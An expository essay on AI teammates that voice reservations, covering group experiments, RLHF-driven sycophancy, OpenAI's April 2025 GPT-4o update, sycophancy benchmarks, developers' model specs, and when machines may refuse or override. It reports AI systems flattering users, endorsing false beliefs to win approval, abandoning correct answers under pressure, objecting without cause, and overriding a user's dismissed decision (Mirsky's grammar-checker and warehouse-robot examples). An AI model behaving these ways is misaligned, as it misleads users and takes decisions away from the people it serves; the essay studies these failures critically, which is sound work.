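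Students who lost the vote did not have strong negative emotions if the result was good. This suggests that people can tolerate even forceful machine dissent when they soon see that it was right. In many jobs they never find out whether it was right, as when a doctor changes a prescription, so they have much less reason to tolerate the dissent.

The students' self-confidence did not change consistently with whether the team's choice had turned out better or worse than their own. Someone who is outvoted may therefore trust her own judgement less next time even though she was right, or learn nothing from having been wrong.

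Hu and colleagues also found that one AI that was often wrong could considerably reduce the team's performance. To see why, suppose there are only two options, the student is right 70 per cent of the time, each AI is right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

| | Two good AIs | One good AI, one right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote is right | 86% | 71% |
| Student is right when both AIs vote against her | 13% | 47% |

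When both AIs are good, a student who is outvoted should usually be glad of it. If one of them is poor, the vote is barely better than the student's own judgement, and she can infer almost nothing about who is right from being outvoted. If both AIs ran on the same model and always voted alike, the student's equal vote would never change the result, and two reservations from them would deserve no more weight than one.

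### Less room for each other

Even an AI that never opposes anyone can change how people in a group treat each other. In *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (2026), Nia Nixon and colleagues compared 16 teams of two undergraduates and an AI with 17 teams of three undergraduates. The teams discussed a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue for 18 minutes in a text chat. The AI wrote more than anyone else, but its messages contained the least new information. Students who worked with it responded to each other less and reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower status in the team. They felt less valued the more the AI dominated the conversation.

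The consultant Scott Graffius examines the study's limits in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (2026). The AI was a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with a single fixed personality, and the teams were newly formed and had no leader. Students in the AI teams also had one human partner instead of two, which could itself change how people participate and how much they feel part of a group. A third set of teams, with two students and no AI, would have helped separate the effect of the AI from the effect of having fewer human partners. The researchers also observed how much the AI dominated but did not vary it, so they could not establish that its dominance made students feel less valued. Graffius, who sells advice on teamwork, thinks clearer roles could avoid the problem, though he acknowledges that the researchers did not test this.

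Other experiments had roughly similar results. In *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (2025), an autonomous GPT-4 teammate often took over the planning and steered the group's decisions, but was socially detached. In a physical coordination task in virtual reality, Qin (2025) found that teams with an AI did worse than all-human teams, especially when the task was harder. People on the teams with an AI were also less engaged and communicated less with each other. These effects persisted even as their opinion of the AI improved, so thinking better of an AI teammate does not show that the team is working well.

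These experiments concern an AI's presence and talkativeness, not its objections. An AI that speaks only when it has a serious doubt would leave people much more room to talk to each other, and might have little effect on belonging. The hiring experiment gives some support for this. Its AI spoke only when it scored an intervention as useful, and people with and without it rated their group's discussion about the same. An AI that answers every proposal with a counterargument is more likely to have the effect Nixon and colleagues describe.

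Distrusting an AI does not fully protect a group from its bad objections either. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) compared teams with helpful and unhelpful AI assistants. Members trusted the unhelpful assistant less, but it still drew their attention to the parts of the task it mentioned and influenced the words they used. The paper suggests that an AI might also bring teammates closer together by giving them an outsider to contrast themselves with. A group that unites against its AI could more easily dismiss a sound reservation, and a false alarm that nobody believes could still change what the group discusses.

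## Do today's language models object when they should?

In most of the group experiments, the AI dissented because researchers had told it to. Without such instructions, a language model may be sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic teammate is least likely to object when its partner is confidently wrong, which is when an objection would be most useful.

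### How training on approval can produce agreement

A language model first learns to predict text. Its developer then usually trains it further to give answers that people like, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two answers to the same message and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns from these choices to score any answer. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

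Suppose a user mentions that he takes antibiotics for colds. One answer goes along with this, and another explains that antibiotics do not work against viruses. If raters choose the agreeable answer slightly more often, the reward model will learn to score agreement slightly higher, and training the language model to maximize that score will make it agree more often. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the raters may not know that the user is wrong.

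In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that human raters favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs, all else being equal. They used a public set of human comparisons released by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. They described each pair of answers by 23 features, such as whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, and used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the raters' choice. The model predicted 71.3 per cent of choices it had not seen, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

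A small preference can have a large effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy narrowly, as endorsing a false belief that the user has signalled, and treats the last step of training as a contest between two forces. One pushes the model towards high scores, and the other holds it close to its original behaviour. A number β sets the strength of the push. In the simplest case, where answers either agree or correct and differ in nothing else:

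odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × score gap)

If raters choose the agreeable answer 55 per cent of the time, a standard reward model scores it higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.2. The table shows how training changes a hypothetical model that initially endorsed the false belief 30 per cent of the time.

| Strength of the push (β) | Share of answers that endorse the false belief |
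|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 20 | 96% |

Something similar happens if the developer doesn't change the model but has it write several answers each time and shows the user only the highest-scoring one. With eight answers, there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one endorses the false belief, and the user will see that answer if it scores even slightly higher than the others.

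By the same arithmetic, a push can also reduce sycophancy. If raters chose the correction 55 per cent of the time, a push of 10 would reduce agreement from 30 per cent to about 5. The direction in which raters lean therefore matters a great deal, and they do not always lean towards agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of human comparisons with a grader that took into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, the size of the difference varied between datasets, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate. Rewarding a model for agreeing with a correct user is not rewarding flattery, but there is a risk that the reward model will learn to favour agreement whether or not the user is right.

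### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI describes in unusual detail a case where a model failed to object when it should have. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below an answer. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI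 did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs data.

The new version did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, but none of those the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also did well in a trial with a small number of users, who liked it. That trial was very unlikely to catch the problem, because if people enjoy being agreed with, they will tend to prefer a more sycophantic model.

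The warning came from some expert testers, who said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite these impressions because the numbers were favourable. It dismissed a sound reservation, in the terms used for the prescribing software. The testers had only a vague doubt to set against precise evidence, which can easily happen when someone notices a problem that no one has set out to measure.

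By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and users like the product. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether in February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

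In the weeks before the faulty update, GPT-4o was also checking consultations at the Penda clinics in Nairobi. It objected often there, following Penda's instructions on when to do so. The job a model is given can outweigh a tendency it learned in training.

### Measuring three different failures

A test of sycophancy has to establish whether the user was right, because the rate at which a model agrees doesn't show whether it objects to the right things. Suppose users bring two models the same 100 plans, of which 20 are flawed. The first model objects to exactly those 20. The second objects to 20 plans at random, so it catches about 4 of the flawed ones and questions 16 sound ones. Both agree with their users 80 per cent of the time, but only the first is a useful critic. The test also has to distinguish between a model that never objects, one that objects and then backs down, and one that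 objects without cause.

*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tested whether models object to false statements in mathematics, where truth does not depend on opinion. It altered recent competition problems so that the statement to be proved was false, then asked models to prove it. In 29 per cent of cases, even the best model, GPT-5, produced a "proof" instead of pointing out the error. Some of these failures may reflect weak mathematics rather than a tendency to agree with the user, since a model cannot object to an error it has not noticed. The effect on the user is the same, but better reasoning would help with the first problem and different training rewards with the second.

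An AI teammate that raises a sound objection and drops it at the first sign of annoyance may do more harm than one that says nothing, because its partner will take the retreat as confirmation that the decision was right. To test whether models back down when they are correct, Sharma and colleagues told them that a correct answer did not seem right and asked whether they were sure. Claude 1.3, an early model, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

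However, a model is sometimes right to give way when a user challenges its answer. Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 90 are correct. Users challenge 6 of the 10 wrong answers and 9 of the 90 right ones. A challenge then raises the chance that the answer was wrong from 10 to 40 per cent, so the model has good reason to check its work. But if it gave way every time, it would correct 6 wrong answers and make 9 correct ones wrong.

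*SycEval* (2025), by Fanous and colleagues, tested how often models change right and wrong answers when challenged. It used mathematical and medical questions and versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that have since been superseded. The models changed their answers in the direction of the challenge in 58 per cent of cases. The change was from wrong to right in about 44 per cent of cases and from right to wrong in about 15 per cent. The second figure is the relevant one when a teammate's objection is sound. Challenges that included a citation were the most likely to move models from right answers to wrong ones. This is a problem for hospitals, where a senior doctor can usually cite a paper that supports her view.

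**Objecting without cause.** A developer that trains hard against sycophancy may end up with a model that quibbles. A test made up entirely of false claims cannot detect this, because a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. *Protecting the well-being of our users* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the trade-off. Anthropic had newer models continue conversations in which its earlier models had been sycophantic, which is a severe test because the new model starts from a string of flattering replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed course appropriately 37 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 16.5 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 10 per cent. Anthropic attributed Haiku's better score to training that emphasised pushing back, which it said could feel excessive to users in its tests. It had reduced this tendency in Opus.

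"Excessive" here describes an impression, not a false-alarm rate. Users might find a model's objections excessive because many are wrong, or because they are right but unwelcome. A developer that cannot tell which is the case may train out sound objections along with needless ones.

All these figures are for models from 2025 or earlier, and developers have released several generations since. Broader tests suggest that behaviour has improved. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, report that GPT-4o followed OpenAI's own written rules 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 per cent and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 per cent. But the test has only 596 short, everyday prompts for 225 rules of every kind, fewer than three per rule on average, and another OpenAI model marks the responses. The overall scores do not measure any of the three failures separately, and such prompts put little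 pressure on a model to back down.

OpenAI evidently did not consider the problem solved. On 29 October 2026 it updated the GPT-6 model that free users get, partly to reduce overly flattering language, according to release notes collected in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Less flattery is welcome, but it is a change in tone, and a model can still endorse a bad plan without flattering the user.

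### What developers ask of a model that disagrees

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents describing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's revised Model Spec rests on five values, including honesty and what it calls human agency, meaning people's ability to make their own decisions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), quotes the passage most relevant to voicing reservations. According to this passage, a model that aims for immediate approval fails its user where he most needs help, but one that privately decides what he "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model should therefore consider how the user might respond to information he has overlooked. If he is about to send an angry email that he may regret, the model can raise this and help him reflect, but it should not treat the decision it predicts he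 will eventually make as one he has already made.

One of the new examples closely resembles the amoxicillin order. A user asks the model to order chicken pad thai, and the model finds an old order confirmation in which he mentioned a severe peanut allergy. The model should tell him what it found and ask whether he wants to add a note about peanuts, rather than just placing the order or silently adding the note. As in the hospital, asking lets the person who knows decide. Mowshowitz thinks the example is poorly chosen, since pad thai normally comes with peanuts and someone with the allergy would be unlikely to order it. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.

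The Model Spec also covers a user who tells the model not to let him order sweets on impulse, then later asks for a lava cake. The model should remind him of the earlier instruction, but order the cake if he says he still wants it. Mowshowitz would prefer to let people bind themselves more firmly. OpenAI's choice fits its general view, set out in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, that a model should follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and any applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI accepts that not everyone will like every result.

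In OpenAI's Model Spec, how firmly a rule holds depends on its rank. A user must explicitly override a "user-level" rule, while context alone can displace a "guideline". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* describes the February 2025 version, in which the rule against sycophancy was at user level, but the advice to point out possible problems with what the user wants was only a guideline. A hurried or impatient user might therefore stop getting volunteered objections without asking for that, though he would still be entitled to an honest answer if he asked for one. The current version treats slanted answers similarly. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that a user may request a particular perspective, but the model should not infer such a request merely from what it thinks he would like to hear.

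Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, takes much the same position, though Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. Under the constitution, Claude should behave as a highly ethical and competent professional would, which includes giving honest opinions and flagging a course of action that seems mistaken while respecting the other person's final decision. If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix the bug as asked. According to the constitution, stopping for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a potentially destructive action.

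On an ordinary disagreement, both companies want the model to state its doubt and then comply. Both also describe requests the model should decline, but those are a separate matter from doubting a partner's judgement. In the cake and bug examples, one objection is enough. Aviation's two-challenge rule calls for a second objection if the first is ignored, but a user who says "I want the cake anyway" has heard the objection and made his decision. The case is harder when a user repeats his instruction without showing that he took in the objection, as the captain at Tenerife did.

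Neither document sets a probability of error above which the model should speak. The Model Spec has the model raise its considerations "when appropriate". This leaves room for judgement, which is reasonable in a document meant to cover everything from recipes to surgery. But it also leaves the balance between missed errors and false alarms to training, which human approval again influences. If raters find most objections tiresome, the model will learn to object rarely. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised text.

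### What agreement does to the person who receives it

People have some reason to want a model that agrees with them if its agreement only makes work more pleasant. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues tested whether such agreement has other effects. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, they compared the effects of sycophantic and less sycophantic answers about conflicts with other people. In one experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with the AI.

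People who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers as better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. Training on such ratings would reward the model for misleading users. The experiments concerned quarrels, where there is often no agreed answer, and a doctor may be less attached to a prescription than most people are to their side of an argument. But the results show that agreement can do harm even when the model says nothing false, by reducing people's doubts about their own conduct.

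When asked in general terms, people say they don't want a sycophantic AI. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 22 Microsoft employees and a survey of 1,534 more in July and August 2026. About half of the survey's respondents rated how important various qualities were in a human colleague, and the other half rated the same qualities in an AI. Respondents wanted non-sycophancy, which the survey explained as not just telling you what you want to hear, more strongly from an AI than from a person. One wrote, "I don't need a lap dog or yes man!" The paper groups non-sycophancy with expertise, availability and knowing whom to ask under the name "Straight Talker", and this group averaged 4.35 out of 5 for an AI and 3.98 for a human.

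The interviewees did not want to hand over the decision to an AI. One hoped that an AI would question an instruction to delete a code repository, but added that it should not refuse without a reason. Respondents disagreed about whether an AI should take the initiative at all, and one described having to repair the damage after an AI acted before they had intended to do anything. Another had found that the model undermined them when they addressed it nicely and gave way when they addressed it firmly. If that is common, the most domineering partners will hear the fewest objections, as in a cockpit with a steep authority gradient.

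These are stated preferences from employees of one technology company, and only about one in nine of those invited returned the survey. They need not conflict with the results of Cheng and colleagues, because a person can sincerely want a candid colleague and still give a lower rating to an answer that told her she was wrong. A developer who asks users what kind of model they want may therefore build a quite different model from one who counts their clicks, and asking seems the better guide for a teammate whose job includes disagreeing.

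Agreeable AI might also change how people treat each other. One of the interviewees predicted that as AI tools become more agreeable, people may start to expect the same of their colleagues, and "ordinary disagreement may be experienced as rudeness". Choudhuri and colleagues did not measure this, so it is only one employee's forecast, though a plausible one. If it is right, a junior doctor or first officer who already hesitates to question a superior would find it even harder. Researchers could test the forecast by randomly assigning people to work for some weeks with a more or less agreeable assistant, then having a colleague raise the same objection to each person's plan and asking that person how rude it seemed.

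## How should a reservation be put?

Designers of a model that voices reservations must choose when a reservation appears, whether it is a statement or a question, how much effort it demands of the human partner and how much it explains. Each choice can change a, the chance that a reservation corrects a wrong decision, and b, the chance that it spoils a right one. The aim is to increase a − b.

### Should the human decide first?

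An AI can voice a reservation only about a decision its partner has already made. A hospital could avoid much of this disagreement by showing doctors the AI's view before they form their own. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 American doctors, who diagnosed written cases using a specially instructed version of GPT-4. One group of 27 saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other 43 answered first and pasted their answers into the system. The system returned its own analysis, a table of agreements and disagreements, and a critique of each diagnosis. The doctors could then revise their answers.

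| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors before seeing the AI's view | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who saw the AI's view first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). Among those who answered first, the AI's reply raised this part of the score in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

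These results seem to favour letting the AI go first, but the AI alone scored higher than the unaided doctors, so doctors who anchored on its answer were usually anchoring on a better one. Anchoring on a weaker AI would do harm. The two groups also received different advice. When doctors answered first, the AI saw their answers and seems to have relied on them, despite being instructed to disregard them. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group and found that the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48 per cent of the doctor-first cases, but in only 3 per cent of the AI-first cases. The doctor-first group may therefore have done worse partly because its second opinion was not independent.

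*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured this influence in 21 configurations of eight models, all since superseded. Each model analysed 61 published cases, first alone and then with notes from a simulated clinician. When the notes left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average than they had alone. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. These notes also proposed harmful next steps, and a model that adopts such a step as its own recommendation will not voice a reservation about it. GPT-4o repeated 78 per cent of the steps that experts considered potentially fatal, and GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 26 per cent.

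Being told that the clinician was unsure helped three models recover the lost accuracy. A more direct remedy is for the AI to analyse the case before it receives the doctor's decision, and only then compare the two, as the German mammography system already does. The AI can still use the doctor's reasoning in the comparison. Notes from an expert clinician made models include the correct diagnosis more often, by 20.4 points, though partly because the models copied it from the notes.

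### Asking instead of telling

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, tested whether an AI's questions help people judge logical validity better than its explanations do. They had 204 people judge statements on divisive social issues. Some participants had no help, some read an AI's explanation, and some read a question that the AI had made from the relevant information. In an invented example, someone argues that a tax harms business because one shop closed soon after the tax began. The AI could explain that one closure cannot support a general claim, or it could ask, "Does one shop's closure show that the tax harms business in general?"

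Participants who read questions identified flawed statements better than those who read explanations or had no help. According to MIT Media Lab's description of the project, questions also made people more inclined to check the information elsewhere.

However, the AI in this experiment was always correct, so every question pointed people toward the right answer. The result suggests that a question can achieve a high *a*, but the low *b* assumed earlier for the softer question remains untested. Microsoft's design guide *AI-framed questioning*, which uses the same format as an example, warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises testing them with the system's actual users.

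An AI can also comment on a person's reasoning without proposing its own answer. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people, most of them experienced investors, to choose funds for an imaginary cautious saver. In one round, an assistant recommended particular funds. In another, participants wrote out a plan with their reasons, and the assistant inserted comments into the text, for example about overlapping investments. These comments resemble reservations because they concern a plan the person has already made.

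| | Recommendations | Comments on the person's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the task | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Found the AI helpful | 71% | 81% |
| Said it gave them new insights | 67% | 52% |
| Confident before seeing the result | 86% | 67% |
| Satisfied after seeing the result | 43% | 67% |

When the AI gave recommendations, participants were often confident beforehand and disappointed afterwards, which may be a sign of over-trust. When it gave comments, their confidence beforehand matched their satisfaction afterwards. But 21 people are too few to establish a difference, and the researchers did not test for statistical significance.

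The interviews also showed a weakness in commenting on a finished plan. One participant admitted to "looking for sentences confirming my strategy", and another said that someone who believes strongly in a plan will treat the feedback as noise. People who were still making up their minds found the comments more useful. Similarly, Penda found that clinicians were reluctant to retract a plan they had already explained to the patient. The AI should therefore wait until its partner has a view of her own, but speak before she has put much work into it or told anyone about it.

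Reicherts and colleagues also describe an experiment by Ma and colleagues that came closer to pure dissent. It compared three approaches, which were giving a recommendation, listing balanced evidence, and listing evidence against the user's choice. Each had advantages, and recommendations were not always best. But the task was simple text classification, where a person has little of the private context that a doctor has.

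### Making people stop and think

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think before they can accept advice. It might require them to answer first, wait for the advice or request it. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that such functions reduced over-trust, but that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of clarifying questions, describes the same trade-off in its review of earlier research. A company that chooses designs by user ratings would tend to remove the ones that best reduce over-trust. The investors tolerated effort better, splitting 11 to 10 between recommendations and the assistant that made them write out their reasons. People who care about a decision may mind the extra work less than online workers doing short tasks for pay.

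Reducing over-trust is useful only if people continue to accept good advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested both over-trust and acceptance of good advice with 400 online participants, who answered two logic questions from a law-school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers mixed good and bad advice. One group read plain advice, and another read the same advice followed by a reminder to verify it. A third saw highlighting on words the model was uncertain about. The fourth read an argument that did not state the answer. The table covers the logic questions on which the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

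| Form of advice | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% |

The columns correspond only roughly to a and b, because "bad advice" includes wrong advice to people whose first answer was also wrong. With plain advice, the columns have similar values, so participants were poor at telling good advice from bad. Highlighting and implicit answers made them follow bad advice less often, but apparently good advice less often too.

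Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio of good to bad advice that participants followed. That is weak evidence, because Bo and colleagues tested this ratio 12 times across the two tasks, and one significant result could easily be chance. No version detectably improved the accuracy of participants' final answers. A reminder on every message would probably lose its effect, as repeated alerts may.

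All three additions made people rate the advice as less helpful. On the logic questions, participants' confidence rose more when they had misjudged the advice than when they had judged it correctly. So if a doctor becomes more certain after reading an objection, that is weak evidence that she has dealt with it well.

These experiments slow people down before they accept advice, whereas many hospital alerts slow them down before they dismiss it, by requiring a click or a typed reason. If a doctor can accept a reservation with one click but has to write a sentence to reject it, a tired doctor has a reason to give up a correct order. Making dismissal harder makes more sense where the main problem is that doctors trust the software too little, as it seemed to be at Penda. Where too much and too little trust are both common, the software could ask for a short reason whichever way the doctor decides.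 That would take longer but would not favour either answer.

### Confidence, reasons and evidence

A statement of confidence can help someone decide which objections to follow. Take again the doctor who is 60 per cent sure of her decision when an AI that errs independently of her disagrees. If she knows only that the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, she should change her mind every time. If the AI reports 55 per cent confidence in this particular objection, the chance that she is wrong is

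0.4 × 0.55 ÷ (0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.45) ≈ 45 per cent

and she should keep her decision. If it reports 95 per cent, the chance that she is wrong is 93 per cent. She can now give up fewer correct decisions without dismissing the strongest objections.

This works only if the figures are calibrated. One of the quiz players' AI teammates, for example, was very confident in a wrong answer. Vague wording is even less useful. According to *Is That Clear?*, phrases such as "I'm not sure" can make people rely less on a model's answers. If the phrase appears on both sound and unsound objections, it will reduce a as well as b. The highlighting in the experiment by Bo and colleagues had another fault, because it marked words that the model had been less likely to generate, and these do not necessarily correspond to the claims most likely to be false.

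Reasons are harder to judge, because a bad objection can come with a reason that sounds good. *Is That Clear?* cites research in which explanations increased acceptance of both correct and incorrect recommendations without improving the joint result. In an experiment with 589 people, Danry and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive AI explanations were more persuasive than honest explanations or wrong verdicts with no explanation. Explanations with faulty logic were less credible, which gave readers some protection, but a valid argument from a false premise has no faulty logic for them to notice.

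Explanations help more when the reader can check them. During the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI claimed that a patient had a fever. A doctor pointed out that the case did not include one, and the AI conceded that 99.6°F (about 37.6°C) was not technically a fever. The doctor could catch the mistake because the AI had named a fact he could check against the record. A diagnosis alone, or a general account of why the illness was likely, would not have given him one. *Is That Clear?* reports that giving sources helped people reject a language model's wrong answers. But sources and explanations also made people less willing to ask follow-up questions, perhaps because the answer already looked complete.

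When the AI voices a reservation, it can counter that impression by saying what is still unknown and what evidence would settle the matter. None of these experiments isolated the effect of doing so. The argument for it is that it points the doctor to the fact the decision depends on, which she may already know.

### One wrong dose, three reservations

Suppose a doctor orders 80 mg of enoxaparin, an injected blood thinner, twice a day. The kidneys clear the drug, so when they work poorly it builds up and can cause bleeding. The patient's last recorded kidney function was 25 ml per minute, and below 30 the usual treatment is one injection a day. The order is therefore wrong unless the kidneys have recovered since that test. The software could put its reservation in any of the following ways.

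| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Bare alert | "Warning: enoxaparin dose too high." |
| Question | "What is this patient's latest kidney function?" |
| Reasoned objection | "The last recorded kidney function was 25 ml per minute, on Monday. Below 30, enoxaparin is usually given once a day, so this order may be double the usual dose. About 7 in 10 objections like this have been correct. No later test is on record, and a new one would settle it." |

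The bare alert is the quickest to read, but it gives the doctor no way to tell whether it is sound, so her response will depend mostly on how much she trusts the software's alerts in general. If she is used to false alarms, she will probably dismiss it, as clinicians dismiss most drug-interaction alerts. If she trusts them, she may halve the dose for a patient whose kidneys have recovered, leaving him at greater risk of a clot. Still, a wrong alert will probably mislead fewer people if it is bare than if it comes with a persuasive explanation.

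The question should work best when the doctor has a newer result or is willing to look for one. If the result is normal, she can keep the correct order without having to resist a claim that she is wrong. If it is low, she may see the problem herself, as the participants who read questions did with flawed arguments. But she may answer from memory or not see why she is being asked. When Bo and colleagues left the last step of the bean calculation to readers, the share who moved towards bad advice fell from 85 to 57 per cent, but the share who moved towards good advice also fell, from 91 to 67 per cent. The question will therefore probably lead doctors to change fewer correct orders than the other versions would, but also to correct fewer wrong ones.

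The reasoned objection should correct the most errors, because it includes both the result and the rule that the doctor may have overlooked. The date shows her that the result is old, and the last sentence describes what could overturn the objection. Without these details, she could not easily check the explanation and would be more likely to give up a correct dose. But the reasoned objection is also the longest version, and a doctor who sees twenty like it in a day may stop reading before she reaches the date.

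For a dose that could cause serious bleeding, the reasoned objection seems the best choice if the software has good grounds to think the order is wrong. If its grounds are weaker, it could ask the question first and state the objection only if the doctor's answer doesn't resolve the conflict, as in graded assertiveness. If she replies that this morning's result was 70, the software can record that result and let the order stand.

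## When may a machine refuse or override?

Suppose the doctor reads the reasoned objection about enoxaparin, has no newer kidney test, and keeps the double dose anyway. The software could let the order through, decline to send it (a refusal), or halve the dose itself (an override). Some researchers argue that a teammate that always defers is least useful when its partner is most mistaken. Others reply that a machine can easily misjudge when its partner is mistaken.

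### The guide dog at the kerb

Guide dogs are trained to stay where they are if their handler tells them to move on when a car is coming. This behaviour is known as intelligent disobedience. *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge* (Mirsky and Stone, 2021) proposes building a robot that could do the same, and breaks the process into five steps.

| Step | What the robot has to work out | At the kerb |
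|---|---|---|
| Global objectives | Which aims hold whatever the order | Keep the handler safe |
| Local objectives | What the handler wants now | Reach a place across the road |
| Plan recognition | How she means to get it | Cross here, now |
| Consistency check | Whether her plan conflicts with those aims | She would walk in front of a car |
| Mediation | What to do about the conflict | Wait, or lead her to another crossing |

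A robot that only stops at obstacles could do without the third step, but it couldn't offer an alternative. Mirsky similarly distinguishes rejecting a single command from considering the plan it serves. A guide robot might safely take the next turn its handler asks for, but recognise that the route leads to a crossing she can't manage. It can then propose a different route before any danger arises.

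Mirsky and Stone want the robot to try to resolve some conflicts by asking or explaining, and would judge it partly by how many it resolves without disobeying. But they also want it to make the final decision in certain dangerous situations and be strong enough to stop the handler. Holding her back would be overriding her. A guide dog that stands still at the kerb is only refusing, because its handler can let go of the harness and step into the road alone. Dogs do sometimes go further than refusing, as when they pull a handler away from an obstacle.

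Disobedience is also unusually easy to justify at the kerb, because the dog can see a car that the handler cannot, and a needless refusal only makes her wait a little longer. But in the prescription cases, the doctor may be the one who knows the decisive fact.

Mirsky sorts machines into six levels of autonomy and gives an example of disobedience at each. The last column of the table below classifies her examples in the terms used for the prescribing software.

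| Level of autonomy | Example of disobedience | Type of dissent |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | A factory arm stops because its motor is faulty | None, though it may look like it |
| 1: support | A grammar checker corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user dismissed the suggestion | Override |
| 2: occasional | A robotic vacuum cleaner won't continue when a small animal is in its path | Refusal |
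| 3: limited | A surgical robot pauses a human operator's suturing when it detects unexpected bleeding | Override |
| 4: full, within constraints | A warehouse robot enters a restricted zone in an emergency | Override |
| 5: full | A digital farm manager switches to a type of plant outside its original mission | Override |

The levels describe how much a machine does by itself, not how forcefully it dissents, so even level 1 includes an example of an override. That example is worrying because a lawyer may have had a good reason to keep the wording. It also conflicts with Mirsky's own account of level 1, in which the user decides whether to accept a correction. Permission to disobey should therefore specify what the machine may do and under what circumstances, because its level of autonomy does not determine either.

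Mirsky recommends that researchers begin with settings where the machine and its human partners share the same objectives, define clearly where the machine may act alone, and leave ultimate control with human designers. She observes that machines able to take over from people are found mainly in navigation, where goals and rules are clear and sensors give immediate feedback. Surgery, education and mental health are less suitable. She also warns that someone could turn a machine's ability to disobey against its own safeguards, so she recommends a second layer of protection.

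These limits make her proposal fairly cautious. Shared objectives are the hardest condition to meet, because designers can assume them in a research project but have to establish them before giving a real machine authority over anyone.

### Rejecting a command

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, describe software that lets a robot reject spoken commands. The robot should accept a command only if it knows how to carry it out, is physically able to, and is free to do it now. The speaker's role must also oblige the robot to obey, and the action must not violate a norm, such as the rule against causing harm.

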